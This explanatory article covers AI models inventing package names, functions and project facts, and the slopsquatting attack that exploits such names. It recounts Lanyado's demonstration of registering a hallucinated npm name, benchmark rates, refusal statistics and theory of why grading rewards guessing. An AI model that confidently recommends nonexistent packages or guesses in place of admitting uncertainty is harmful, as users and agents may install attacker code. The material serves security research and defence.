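# Fabricated packages, projects and ecosystem facts in AI-generated technical documentation

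## Packages, registries and what a model can make up

Language models that write code also write much of the text around it, such as install instructions, tutorials, reference pages and answers to programming questions. In that text, a model may name a software package that nobody has published, call a function that a package lacks, link to a page that does not exist or give a project a licence it never had. Invented package names have drawn the most attention because they are also a security problem. A stranger can publish a package under the invented name, and anyone who then follows the model's advice installs the stranger's code.

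### What an install command does

A package is reusable code that someone has published under a name so that other people can install it with one command. A registry is a public service that stores packages by name. The two that matter most here are PyPI, for the programming language Python, and npm, for JavaScript. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026), a study of package names invented by five recent models, reports that the two registries together hold millions of packages.

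Typing `pip install numpy` starts pip, Python's standard installer. It looks up the name numpy on PyPI, picks a version, works out which other packages that version needs (its dependencies), downloads everything and puts the files where Python can find them. The user supplies only a name, so pip installs whichever package has that name, even if the user meant a different one. If no package has it, the command fails harmlessly with an error. A coding agent, which is a language model that can run commands with little or no human review, can issue the same command.

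Installing a package can run code as well as copy files. pip's *Secure installs* guide warns that a default installation "involves running arbitrary code from distributions". Much of the risk comes from source distributions, which the user's computer has to build before use. For packages with a setup.py file, pip's documented build procedure runs that file once to collect the package's metadata and again to build the package, so any other code the publisher put in the file also runs.

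The alternative is a wheel, a ready-made archive. The security company Veracode's *Python Package Installation Attacks* explains that pip unpacks a wheel without running any of its code, but a single dependency available only as a source distribution can still run code during installation. Wheels can also contain code that runs later. The Python Developer Tooling Handbook's *Why Installing a Python Package Can Run Code* describes a malicious release of litellm, a real package, that included a startup file whose code ran every time the user started Python, even for unrelated work.

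For years, npm automatically ran install scripts that came with JavaScript dependencies. Version 12 ended this in July 2026. GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) announced that these scripts now run only if the user allows them. This removes one opportunity for an attacker, but a package's ordinary code still runs once a program loads it.

Churilov notes that anyone with an email address can publish on either registry, and that neither reviews first-time uploads. Names go to whoever claims them first. Under PyPI's *Name Retention* policy, a developer whose project is well known elsewhere cannot use that fame to claim its name from an existing PyPI package, even an obscure one. However, PyPI's maintainers block certain names for security reasons, and they remove malware and empty packages that only reserve a name.

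### Package names and import names

The package name used to install a Python library can differ from the import name used in code. For example, the installation guide for OpenCV, an image-processing library, tells most users to run `pip install opencv-python` and then write `import cv2` in their code. People confuse the two names even when no model is involved. In *I can't install cv2 with pip. Why?*, a thread on Python's discussion forum, the replies explain that PyPI has no package called cv2 and point the user to opencv-python.

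A package's name on PyPI usually matches the name used to import it, but only by convention. PyPI doesn't enforce the match, according to the Python Packaging User Guide's *Distribution package vs. import package*. Only the registry name has to be unique, so several packages can provide the same import name. The guide warns readers not to install a name just because they saw it in an import line, since they may get an unintended or even malicious package.

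A model that writes `import cv2` has written correct code, but a researcher who looks up imported names on PyPI will find nothing under that name and may count it as invented. An earlier version of Churilov's study listed names that all five models had supposedly invented, but 26 of them were correct import names. The current version excludes such a name if the model only imported it. If the model also told the reader to install it, the study still treats the name as a possible invention, because an install command fetches whatever is registered under that exact name.

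*Slopsquatting* (Schipper, 2026) gives a similar example from JavaScript. `@ember/service` is a valid import in the Ember web framework, but it has no registry entry of its own. Its code comes in a package called ember-source.

### Kinds of fabrication

A package hallucination is a model's reference to a package that did not exist in the relevant registry when the model produced it. In 2023, ChatGPT told a researcher to install an npm package for connecting to the ArangoDB database, but nobody had published a package under the name it gave. A name that exists on npm but not on PyPI is a hallucination if the model offers it to a Python user. *PackMonitor* (2026), a paper on preventing these errors, likewise includes names from the wrong ecosystem. A name still counts as a hallucination if somebody registers it a week later. The definition also covers packages that once existed and have since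 disappeared, although a model that recommends one of those may have learned the name from its training data rather than made it up.

A model can also make up features of a real package. For example, tabula-py reads tables from PDF files, and its PyPI page, *tabula-py 2.10.0*, shows a function called `read_pdf`. A model asked about Word documents might follow the pattern and write `tabula.read_docx`, which does not exist. The program would stop with an error at that line, but an outsider could not exploit the mistake by registering anything on PyPI, because only the project's maintainers can add functions to the package.

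A model can also make up a repository (the online folder where a project keeps its code) or some other link. For example, a tutorial on tabula-py might link to a collection of practice PDFs on GitHub that doesn't exist, so readers who click the link get an error page.

A model can also make up ecosystem facts, which are checkable claims about a software project, such as its version, licence, maintainer, features or popularity. For example, the claim "tabula-py works without Java" would be false, because the package's PyPI page lists Java 8 or later as a requirement. Users would discover this error the first time they ran the package on a computer without Java. But a wrong licence or an inflated number of users produces no error message, so a reader may repeat the claim in other documents without having a reason to doubt it.

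Two kinds of error look like fabrication and need separate treatment. One is naming a real package that is the wrong one. For example, someone who wants to read tables from PDFs may be told to run `pip install tabula`, an easy mistake because tabula is the import name of tabula-py. But the tabula package on PyPI, described there as "Ascii table", is different software that formats tables as plain text. Schipper dates its last release to November 2012. The mix-up is common enough that tabula-py's *FAQ* tells users who have installed tabula to remove it, because the two packages conflict over the import name, and then install tabula-py.

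An existence check, which looks up whether any package in the registry has a given name, does not catch this error because tabula exists. The tabula page also carries PyPI's standard notice that the site is "a repository for distributing packages, not a service for auditing them". The package comes only as a source distribution, the form that can run the publisher's code during installation.

Researchers do not agree on what to call such cases. According to Schipper, Raj and Sahu (2026) use tabula as an example of a hallucinated name in *Names Can Hurt*. Tabula does not meet the definition above, because the package existed when the model named it. The user still gets the wrong software. Researchers who count these cases will report a higher rate than those who leave them out, even for the same model and questions.

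Outdated claims are also different from invented ones, because they were once true. An older release of *tabula-py* worked with Java 7, according to its PyPI page. The current release needs Java 8 or later, so a tutorial that still recommends Java 7 is out of date, not fabricated. The statement that npm runs dependencies' install scripts by default became outdated in July 2026, and many security guides presumably still contain it. Comparing a document with today's registry will mark both outdated and invented claims as false. Telling them apart requires a record of what was true when the document appeared, or when the model's training data ended.

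### Slopsquatting and two older attacks

Slopsquatting means registering a package name that models tend to invent, so that people or agents who follow a model's suggestion install the registrant's code. People often confuse it with two older attacks in which a user also asks for one thing and receives another.

Typosquatting means registering a misspelling of a real package's name to catch typing errors. According to Churilov, the false name is usually one or two edits away from the real one. The practice is well known, and *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026) cites a 2016 master's thesis on it. A defender can search for new names that look suspiciously like popular ones, but a name invented by a model may not resemble any existing package closely enough for such a search to find it.

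Dependency confusion works even when every package name is correct. Many companies keep private packages in their own registry and set up their installers to check a public registry too. Andrew Nesbitt, who created the package-data service Ecosyste.ms, gives the example of a company with a private package at version 1.2.0 and an attacker who publishes a package of the same name on npm as version 99.0.0. Some installers install whichever version number is higher, so the public package replaces the private one. The security researcher Alex Birsan publicized the method in February 2021, after using it to get code into the systems of more than 35 large companies, including Apple and Microsoft. He earned over $130,000 in rewards for reporting the flaw.

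Typosquatting relies on typing mistakes, dependency confusion on badly configured installers, and slopsquatting on a model suggesting the wrong package name. Nesbitt suggests that the last two could combine. A model trained on leaked company code might suggest the name of a private package, and an attacker who had registered that name publicly would then reach the company that uses it. Nesbitt calls this speculative and had not seen a documented case.

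### How the idea and the word arose

Concern about which packages models suggest predates ChatGPT. In 2021 OpenAI introduced Codex, a language model fine-tuned on public code. The accompanying paper, *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), included a security review that tested whether Codex would suggest vulnerable, malicious or typosquatted packages and judged the likelihood "low in aggregate". However, when the user typed the beginning of a misspelled name that had belonged to a typosquatted package since removed from PyPI, Codex completed it.

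So the test covered users' misspellings but not names that the model made up, and the low rating does not apply to those names. The way people used such tools at the time may explain this gap. Codex completed code as a programmer typed, and the paper's economic appendix assumed that users would mostly begin typing the name of a package they already knew. The same appendix said that people might later rely on the model to choose packages, much as they would use a search engine.

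In June 2023, *Can you trust ChatGPT's package recommendations?* (Lanyado, 2023) showed how an attacker could exploit package names that ChatGPT makes up. Bar Lanyado, then at the security company Vulcan Cyber, asked ChatGPT several hundred common programming questions, and more than a quarter of the answers included at least one package that nobody had published. One was an npm package for ArangoDB. Lanyado published a harmless package under that name, then posed as an unsuspecting developer and asked ChatGPT a similar question. ChatGPT recommended the same name, which now led to Lanyado's package. When installed, the package sent the computer's name and a file path to a server that Lanyado controlled.

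Every step of the attack worked, but Lanyado played both attacker and developer, so the demonstration had no real victim. The question also explicitly asked for an install command, which probably made a guess more likely. Lanyado's *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* reports a later test, on a live registry, of how many strangers would install such a package.

Lanyado called the technique "AI package hallucination". The name "slopsquatting" came two years later, in April 2025, from a conversation between Nesbitt and Seth Larson, a developer-in-residence at the Python Software Foundation. They were discussing registries' logs of failed lookups, which show what non-existent packages people have tried to install and therefore which invented names would be most valuable to an attacker. Nesbitt remarked that the attack needed a good name, Larson suggested the word, and Nesbitt posted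 it on the social network Mastodon. It combines "typosquatting" with "AI slop", a dismissive term for low-quality machine output (University of Wisconsin–Madison, *Informal discussion on 'slopsquatting' and package hallucination attacks*, 2025).

The word spread within days. Gooding (2025) used it on 8 April in an article for the security company Socket, and on 12 April the software developer Simon Willison (2025) reposted Nesbitt's definition, which calls slopsquatting "the AI brother of typosquatting". Academic researchers, including Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025) in *Package Hallucinations*, have mostly kept the older term for the model's error. The two terms are not interchangeable, because a model can hallucinate a package that no attacker ever registers, in which case the user sees only an error message.

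## Benchmarks that count invented packages

Most estimates of how often models invent packages come from benchmarks. Researchers ask a model thousands of programming questions, collect the package names in its responses and look up each name in the registry. The rate depends on the model and the questions, but also on how the researchers collect the names and which total they divide by.

Benchmarks commonly use two rates. The mention-level rate is the share of a model's package references that are invented. The generation-level rate is the share of its responses that contain at least one invented reference. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and makes 300 package references. If 15 of those references are invented and they appear in 12 of the responses, the mention-level rate is 5% and the generation-level rate is 12%.

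### The 2024 baseline

*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024) is the standard point of comparison for later work. It tested 16 models from 2023 and early 2024. Three were commercial models from OpenAI (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo), and the other 13 were open models that anyone can download, such as CodeLlama, DeepSeek Coder and Mistral. Spracklen and colleagues presented the final version at the USENIX Security conference in August 2025, where it won a Distinguished Paper Award.

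Half of the prompts were popular questions from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. For the other half, a language model turned the description of each of the most downloaded packages on PyPI and npm into a programming task. Each model received about 19,200 prompts per language, except that two models specialized in Python received no JavaScript prompts. This produced 576,000 code samples.

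The researchers did not read package names from import lines, because an import name does not reliably identify a package. They collected names in three other ways:

- They searched the responses for `pip install` and `npm install` commands, which the models had written without being asked.
- They showed each code sample to the model that had written it and asked which packages the code needed.
- They gave the model the original question again and asked which packages would help to solve it.

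A name counted as invented if it was missing from a 10 January 2024 list of all PyPI or npm packages. The models made 2.23 million package references, of which 440,445 (19.7%) were invented, with 205,474 different names among them. The average rate was 5.2% for the commercial models and 21.7% for the open ones.

GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate of invented packages. Its often-quoted 3.59% covers only Python, and its JavaScript rate was 4.00%. CodeLlama 7B had the highest rates, at 26% in Python and 36% in JavaScript. All 14 models tested in both languages invented packages more often in JavaScript.

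Nearly all of this data came from follow-up questions that asked the models for packages. Install commands account for only about 67,600 references across all the models, or 3% of the total. The instructions for the follow-up questions made it hard to answer "none". In the third method, the reply had to begin with a package name, even if the task needed only Python's standard library.

Pressing models for package names may have raised the rates of the open models. About 14% of the packages in their install commands did not exist, compared with 23% of all their package references. For the OpenAI models, the figures were 5.5% and 5.1%. The comparison is rough because models wrote install commands for only some questions. Even so, 19.7% better describes how often models invent packages when pressed for names than how often they do so in ordinary answers.

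Spracklen and colleagues describe their results as a lower bound because attackers might already have registered some invented names by January 2024, and those names would have been counted as real. That source of error would lower the measured rate, but others, such as the wording of the follow-up questions, raise it.

Their rates for GPT-3.5 (5.76%) and GPT-4 (4.05%) were also four to six times lower than the 24.2% and 22.2% that Lanyado had reported for the same models. Much of the gap may come from a difference in what was counted. Lanyado's 2023 test counted answers that included at least one invented package. If the 24.2% and 22.2% figures did the same, they are rates per answer, not per package reference. GPT-3.5 made about four package references per Python prompt. If each had an independent 5.76% chance of being invented, about 21% of answers would contain at least one invented package.

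The models with the lowest rates of invented packages also scored highest on EvalPlus, which tests whether generated code works, and tended to choose from a smaller set of well-known packages. *Importing Phantoms* (Krishna, Galinkin and colleagues, 2025) covered Python, JavaScript and Rust. In that study, too, models with better scores on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, generally invented fewer packages. A coding score is therefore a rough guide to how reliable a model is with package names, but it can't replace measuring this directly.

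### What edit distance can show

Spracklen and colleagues also asked how closely invented names resemble real ones. For each of 76,489 invented Python names, they measured the edit distance to the nearest real package, which is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one name into the other. The distance was one or two for 13.4% of the names, three to five for 37.9%, and six or more for 48.6%. They concluded that most invented names are not simple misspellings.

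Some popular accounts have turned these bands into types of error. In *What is Slopsquatting?*, an article for the security company Aikido, Durnas classifies 13% of the names as typo variants, 38% as conflations of two real things and 51% as pure fabrications. The paper contains no such classification, and the percentages add up to 102. The 51% may be a mix-up with the combined share of the two lower bands (51.3%), which hold the names that most resemble real packages.

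Gooding (2025), in *The Rise of Slopsquatting*, follows the paper more closely but also describes the names in the top band as "fully fabricated". Gooding writes that two CodeLlama models hallucinated in over a third of their outputs. The paper's figures are shares of package references rather than outputs, and they exceed a third only for JavaScript.

Edit distance cannot show how a model arrived at a name. One of Durnas's examples is react-codeshift, an npm name that a security researcher has since registered. It appears to be a conflation of two real packages, jscodeshift, which is six edits away, and react-codemod, which is five. If react-codemod did not exist, the same name would fall in the band that Durnas calls pure fabrication. Some of the distant names may also be real packages in another language, since 8.7% of the invented Python names existed on npm.

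A small edit distance between an invented name and a registered one proves little. PyPI has about 857,000 names and npm has 4.2 million, so many short names resemble a registered one by chance. Churilov found that 81 of 104 frequently invented names were within two edits of some registered package, and lowered the limit to one edit because the two-edit test was uninformative.

### The 2026 replication

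In late April 2026, Churilov ran the prompts from Spracklen and colleagues on five newer models: Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini. Each model answered each prompt once, for a total of 199,840 responses. The fourth version of the paper, from November 2026, replaces all earlier figures.

In one response, Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended a tool for converting a database schema and linked to its npm page, under the name `@dbml/sql-to-dbml`. The package does not exist, although others with the prefix `@dbml` do. (Only the owner of that prefix can publish under it, so an outsider could not exploit this particular mistake.)

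Mention-level rates ranged from 3.63% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.02% for GPT-5.4-mini. Every model did worse in Python (4.4% to 6.0%) than in JavaScript (1.7% to 2.9%), the reverse of the earlier result. The OpenAI models of 2023 and 2024 had rates of 3.6% to 5.8% in Python and 4.0% to 8.7% in JavaScript. At face value, commercial models improved a great deal in JavaScript but not in Python.

The two studies are less comparable than they appear because they collected package names differently. Churilov took names from install commands and import lines, and did not ask the follow-up questions that supplied 97% of the references in the earlier study by Spracklen and colleagues. As a result, Churilov counted about 0.7 package references per response, while Spracklen and colleagues counted about 3.9 per code sample.

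The two studies also found opposite effects of prompt source. Stack Overflow questions led to higher rates of invented packages than machine-written tasks in 29 of the 30 tests by Spracklen and colleagues, but to lower rates in all five models Churilov tested. One plausible explanation is that many Stack Overflow questions need no package. A model that has to name one anyway may make something up, while a model that is only writing code can leave packages out. If so, part of the apparent change between 2024 and 2026 comes from the difference in method.

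Churilov lists further reasons for caution. The prompts have been public since January 2025, so the newer models may have been trained on them, which would lower their rates of invented packages. GPT-5.4-mini was run at its minimal reasoning setting to save money. DeepSeek may have switched to a newer model behind the same name during or shortly after the run.

Churilov also found that the gap between open and commercial models had disappeared, since DeepSeek V3.2, an open model, had a rate of 4.80%. But this is a single leading model, and Churilov does not extend the finding to smaller ones, which still do much worse. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested eight models in Python, JavaScript, Ruby and Rust. A DeepSeek model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that determine a model's behaviour) invented 39% of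 the packages it named. Larger models in the same family had rates 16 to 21 percentage points lower than smaller ones. Rust was especially difficult, and even a DeepSeek model with 6.7 billion parameters invented 45% of the Rust packages it named.

Among the leading models, though, larger models do not always invent packages less often. Claude Haiku 4.5 is the smaller of the two Anthropic models Churilov tested, and it had the lower rate. Churilov has no explanation for this.

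### How refusals change the ranking

GPT-5.4-mini has the highest mention-level fabrication rate of the five models but the lowest generation-level rate. It invented 982 of its about 19,600 package references (5.02%), but only 2.15% of its responses contained an invented package.

The main reason is that GPT-5.4-mini refused 31.51% of the prompts. A refusal names no packages, so it doesn't affect the mention-level rate, but it counts as a response and so lowers the generation-level rate.

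Excluding refusals raises the model's rate of invented packages from 2.15% to 3.1%. The model received 39,969 prompts and invented a package in about 859 responses. It refused about 12,594 prompts and answered about 27,375, and 859 is 3.1% of the prompts it answered. The last column of the table gives the rate without refusals for all five models, calculated from Churilov's figures.

| Model | Invented share of package references | Prompts refused | Share of all responses with an invented package | Share of answered prompts with an invented package |
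|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 1.27% | 2.34% | 2.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 18.77% | 2.75% | 3.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 8.11% | 3.39% | 3.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 1.97% | 2.66% | 2.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 31.51% | 2.15% | 3.1% |

When only answered prompts are counted, GPT-5.4-mini drops from first place to third, and Claude Haiku 4.5 ranks first. GPT-5.4-mini invents a larger share of its package references than Claude Sonnet 4.6 but still ranks above it, because it makes only about 0.7 references per answered prompt, compared with about 1.1 for Sonnet.

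The corrected column is also imperfect, because the prompts a model answers may be easier or harder than the ones it refuses. The "refusals" also include empty responses and replies of "none". Spracklen and colleagues had told their models to reply "None" when a question needed no code, so if Churilov kept that instruction, some of the refusals were correct answers.

Someone deciding whether to trust a particular package suggestion needs the mention-level rate. A company estimating how often its programmers will run into an invented package needs the generation-level rate, preferably with refusals reported next to it.

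### Errors in the counting

Earlier versions of Churilov's paper reported rates of 4.62% to 6.10%. Those versions compared names with package lists from 2025, which were out of date when the models ran in April 2026. They also treated the import names of real packages as package names.

For the fourth version, Churilov looked up every remaining candidate in the live registries, using two methods for each registry and two rounds of checks on 7 and 8 November 2026. A name counted as absent only if every lookup showed it was missing. If a package existed, Churilov compared its creation date with the time of the model's response and counted it as a hallucination only if it was published after the response.

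Churilov's corrections lowered the rates by about a fifth. For Claude Haiku 4.5, they removed 296 of the 1,394 references counted as invented, leaving 1,098. Of those removed, 189 were import names of real packages, 51 were packages that already existed, 44 were names that no registry would accept, 11 had inconclusive checks and one was a spelling variant of a real package. Import names were the largest group of removals for every model.

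The number of distinct names changed even more, from 3,445 to 2,282. Nearly 700 of the discarded names were file paths, template placeholders and other text that the extraction software had mistaken for packages. Each such mistake can add a new name to the count, even if it appears only once among thousands of references. Large totals of distinct names, including the 205,474 from Spracklen and colleagues, therefore deserve more caution than the rates.

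The table that Churilov used to match import names with packages covers only about 1,157 common cases, so some correct but rare import names probably still count as invented. The software also missed packages that a response listed in a requirements file or installed with tools other than pip and npm, so some invented packages may not have been counted. The net effect on the results is unknown.

The older range of 4.62% to 6.10% still appears in the programme of an October 2026 event run by the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF, 2026), in the description of a talk on the study. The range matched the study when the talk took place, a month before the correction, but anyone who finds the programme now will get the wrong numbers.

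Other studies that read import lines and compare them with a saved list of packages may have overstated their rates in the same way. The size of the error will depend on the languages, the models and the age of the list. Spracklen and colleagues are less exposed to it because they asked models for package names directly, so an import name in reply was a real mistake. Their list was also slightly out of date, as it was a few weeks old when the project began in February 2024.

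Standard-library modules are another possible source of error. They come with the programming language, so many have no entry in the registry. Churilov checked the candidates for standard-library names and found none.

The method of averaging can greatly change the result. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, the smallest DeepSeek model had a Python hallucination rate of 35.6% when the researchers pooled all package references, but 20.7% when they averaged the rates for each prompt. Pooling gives more weight to prompts that produce long lists of packages, and those lists probably contain more invented ones.

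The definition of a hallucinated package can make a similar difference. *Names Can Hurt* tested models that run on a user's own computer and flagged 179 of 823 package suggestions as hallucinated, a rate of 21.7%. About half of the flagged names existed on PyPI, but an automated classifier had marked them because their metadata looked suspicious. The rate is about 11% if only nonexistent packages count. The 21.7% equals the average for open models in Spracklen and colleagues, but the two figures measure different things, so the match does not confirm either result.

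### Names that come back

An invented package name is more useful to an attacker if the model produces it again. To measure how often this happens, Spracklen and colleagues randomly sampled 500 prompts that had led to an invented package and ran each one ten more times. The same name came back in all ten runs in 43% of cases, more than once in 58%, and never in 39%. In a later magazine summary, they rounded these results to about 45% for names that always returned and 60% for names that returned at all.

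Most invented names fall at one of two extremes. The sample included only prompts that had already produced an invented name, so the 43% does not apply to programming questions in general.

The temperature setting may also have contributed to the repetition. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses words. In the main experiment, the researchers asked the follow-up questions at a temperature of 0.01, at which a model gives nearly the same reply every time. The paper does not state whether the reruns used this setting. If they did, the low temperature caused some of the repetition, and people using a model at a typical temperature of 0.7 to 1 would see less of it.

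Different models, by contrast, mostly invented different names. In the study, 81% of the distinct invented names were each produced by only one of the 16 models. The pattern held even among models in the same family, which presumably share much of their training data.

Churilov measured the overlap between pairs of models by dividing the number of invented names both models produced by the number either produced. The overlap averaged 0.22 and was highest for DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini, which shared 344 of 1,005 names. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had one of the lowest overlaps, at 0.18, despite coming from the same company.

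A small group of names appeared in every model's output. Churilov's earlier versions reported 127 of these universal names, though the stored data contained 139. The new checks removed 26 correct import names, five packages that already existed, one extraction error and three names that were impossible to classify. That left 104 universal names, 88 for PyPI and 16 for npm.

These 104 names make up less than 5% of the distinct names that the five models invented, but they account for 2,699 of the 6,363 invented references, or 42%. Models tend to share the names that users are most likely to see. The finding that 81% of names belong to a single model can mislead because it gives a name that appeared once the same weight as one that appeared hundreds of times.

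The number of universal names depends on the study's design. Adding a sixth model could only shrink the set, while asking each question several times could enlarge it. An attacker could not use all of the names, because four of the npm names carry a prefix that belongs to an organization.

Some prompts seem to mislead almost any model. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) gave 17 models 270 prompts with a false premise, such as a request to use a package that does not exist. Eleven prompts fooled all 17 models, and ten fooled none. Prompts that mentioned a fictional npm package were particularly effective, with ten of the twelve fooling at least 16 models.

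These results are not comparable with the rates above, because the user supplied the invented name and the model only had to accept it. They are still relevant to how people use the tools, since a programmer who copies an invented package name from one model into a question for another may get instructions for using it instead of a warning.

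## Why models invent names: theory and experiments on causes

### How a model writes a package name

A language model writes a package name the same way as the rest of its answer, one token at a time. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. After `pip install`, the model gives every possible next token a probability, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. It might write opencv-python as "open", "cv" and "-python". Each token only has to be a likely continuation of the text so far. Many real packages have names ending in "-python", so a model can learn this pattern and add "-python" to the name of a library whose package is called something else.

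Nothing in the generation process checks a package name against a registry. Some coding tools let a model search the web or run the install command, which can show whether the package exists. Without such a tool, the model produces real and invented names in the same way, using only what it learned in training.

### Why accurate prediction still produces errors

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give a mathematical account of false statements in general in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They show that a model trained to predict text will normally produce some false statements even if all its training data is true. The proof does not depend on the model writing one token at a time. A later version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, appeared in *Nature* in May 2026.

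It compares generating a statement with judging one. Suppose a model has to sort a pile of statements about packages. Half are true and come from the same source as its training data. The other half are false, picked at random from all the plausible false statements. The model accepts a statement if it gives it a probability above a fixed threshold, and rejects it otherwise. The share of the pile that it sorts wrongly is its misjudgement rate. The theorem is:

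error rate ≥ 2 × misjudgement rate − V/E − δ

The error rate is the probability that the model generates a false statement. V is the number of valid statements, E is the number of plausible false ones, and the threshold is 1/E. The last term, δ, measures calibration as the gap between how often the model generates statements above the threshold and how often such statements occur in the source of its training data.

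The factor of two comes from adding two kinds of misjudgement. If the model accepts some share of the false statements, each has a probability above 1/E, so together they make up at least that share of its output. If it rejects some share of the true statements, the same share of its output, give or take δ, must consist of statements with a probability of 1/E or less. True statements in that range can make up at most V/E of the output, and false ones make up the rest of that share. The two shares add up to twice the misjudgement rate because true and false statements each make up half of the statements being judged.

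For a model that answers questions, V becomes the largest number of valid answers to any one question and E the smallest number of wrong ones. Most programming tasks have far more plausible wrong package names than right ones, so V/E should be small. δ is usually small after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a large body of text. If δ were large, the model could improve its predictions just by scaling some probabilities up or down. When both V/E and δ are small, a pretrained model that misjudges 10% of the pile will generate false statements at least about 20% of the time.

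In a rough practical version of this sorting test, Spracklen and colleagues took real and invented names from four models' answers and asked each model whether each name was a valid Python package. GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 and a DeepSeek model were right more than 75% of the time about names from their own answers. CodeLlama called most names valid.

These scores should not be used in the formula, because the invented names were ones that models had produced, which are probably harder to spot than random ones. The scores also come from the models' answers to a question, whereas the theorem uses their probabilities directly. Still, the result suggests that some models write names they would reject if asked about them.

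### Packages mentioned only once

A model cannot work out a fact that follows no pattern, such as a birthday, if it has never seen it. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) presents a theoretical link between errors about such facts and the share of training facts that appear exactly once. Kalai and colleagues extended the result to models that answer questions and can reply "I don't know".

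Suppose that a model's entire training data consists of ten sentences, each recommending a package for a task:

| Task | Recommended package | Number of sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Calculate with arrays | numpy | 4 |
| Send web requests | requests | 3 |
| Read tables from PDFs | tabula-py | 1 |
| Process images | opencv-python | 1 |
| Edit Excel files | openpyxl | 1 |

Three of the ten sentences are about a task that appears only once, so the seen-once share is 30%. If we hide one sentence at random, the other nine cover its task when it is about numpy or requests, but not when it is one of the last three. There is therefore a 30% chance that they don't cover it. This is also a reasonable estimate of the chance that the next sentence from the same source would be about a task missing from all ten.

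A model that has learned the form of these sentences will still name a package for a task it has never seen. If names follow no pattern and there are thousands of candidates, its guesses for unseen tasks will almost always be wrong, so its overall error rate should be at least about 30%. The model may have memorized the three packages that appear once in the training data, so those are not necessarily the ones it gets wrong. They only indicate how much the data leaves out.

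The exact bound has correction terms. With a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where s is the seen-once share, N is the number of training examples and E is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. For ten sentences, the term with N is about 15, so the bound falls far below zero and guarantees nothing. The term stays above 1 until N reaches about 8,000. With a million examples it is about 0.12, and a seen-once share of 30% would then guarantee an error rate of roughly 18%, minus the other two terms.

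Package names only partly fit the theorem's assumptions. The theorem assumes that each question has a single correct answer, chosen at random, but several packages may do the same job, and many names describe what the package does. Such patterns sometimes let a model guess a name correctly, but they also make its wrong guesses look convincing. The theorem therefore can't predict how often models will invent packages, but it does suggest that they will do worse on packages that their training data rarely mentions.

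### Why models guess when they could abstain

Both bounds matter mainly for base models, which have only been pretrained. Kalai and colleagues argue that such errors are not inevitable in every language model, contrary to a common claim. A program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database and otherwise replies "I don't know" never makes them. This is consistent with the theorem because the program's calibration gap, δ, is large. Developers train their models further after pretraining, which could in principle teach them to say "I don't know" when they lack an answer.

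According to Kalai and colleagues, the usual way of grading models discourages them from saying "I don't know". Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A model that is 30% sure of a package name scores 0.3 points on average by guessing and none by abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed used this all-or-nothing grading. One of the nine is SWE-bench, in which models fix problems in real software projects and automated tests check the result. A fix that depends on a nonexistent package fails those tests, so it scores the same as submitting no fix.

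They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With a threshold of 50%, the deduction is one point. The model that is 30% sure would then average 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 points by guessing, so it would do better to abstain.

The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but it is less clear how much of the guessing in real models comes from such tests. The 2025 paper reviews how benchmarks are graded but does not test how changing the grading affects a model's errors. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, acknowledges that evaluations do not directly cause the errors.

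Search does not remove the incentive to guess, because a model still scores better by guessing when its search finds nothing. Package names are easier to check than most facts, though, because a registry lookup shows whether a name exists, whereas a web search may not turn up an obscure person's birthday.

### How much is due to chance

One possible cause of invented names is random sampling. In this explanation, the model usually gives the right token the highest probability, but the software picks tokens partly at random and sometimes picks a worse one. If this were the main cause, reducing the randomness would prevent most invented names.

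The temperature setting controls how random the choice of each token is. The software raises each token's probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 100%. If two tokens have probabilities of 80% and 20% at a temperature of 1, they have 94% and 6% at 0.5, and 67% and 33% at 2. At temperatures close to zero, the software picks the more likely token almost every time.

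Spracklen and colleagues varied the temperature for four models answering Python prompts. The two OpenAI models invented only slightly more packages at temperature 1 than at 0, but the rate rose sharply between 1 and 2, reaching 31.8% for GPT-3.5 and 8.9% for GPT-4 Turbo. The two open models allowed temperatures up to 5, and at the highest values they named more invented packages than real ones. The results at these high temperatures are weak evidence about everyday use, where typical settings are far lower.

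The models invented about a fifth of the names in the main experiment, even though nearly all of the names came from questions asked at a temperature of 0.01. Most of the invented names must therefore have been the model's most likely answer.

Spracklen and colleagues also tried three settings that stop a model from choosing unlikely tokens. Top-k keeps a fixed number of the most likely tokens, top-p keeps the most likely tokens up to a given total probability, and min-p drops tokens that are much less likely than the top one. None of them lowered the rate of invented packages, which rose by 1.16% on average. They concluded that a model would still invent packages even if it always chose the most likely token. However, if these tests also ran at a temperature of 0.01, the result is unsurprising, because the model was already choosing the most likely token almost every time.

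*Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* compared ordinary sampling with always choosing the most likely token. Across eight models, 24.7% of Python package references were invented with ordinary sampling and 19.3% with the most likely token, so removing the randomness cut the rate by about a fifth. DoLa, which adjusts token probabilities by comparing a model's earlier and later layers, is meant to make output more factual, but it raised the rate to 32.3%.

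### New packages, deleted packages and other languages

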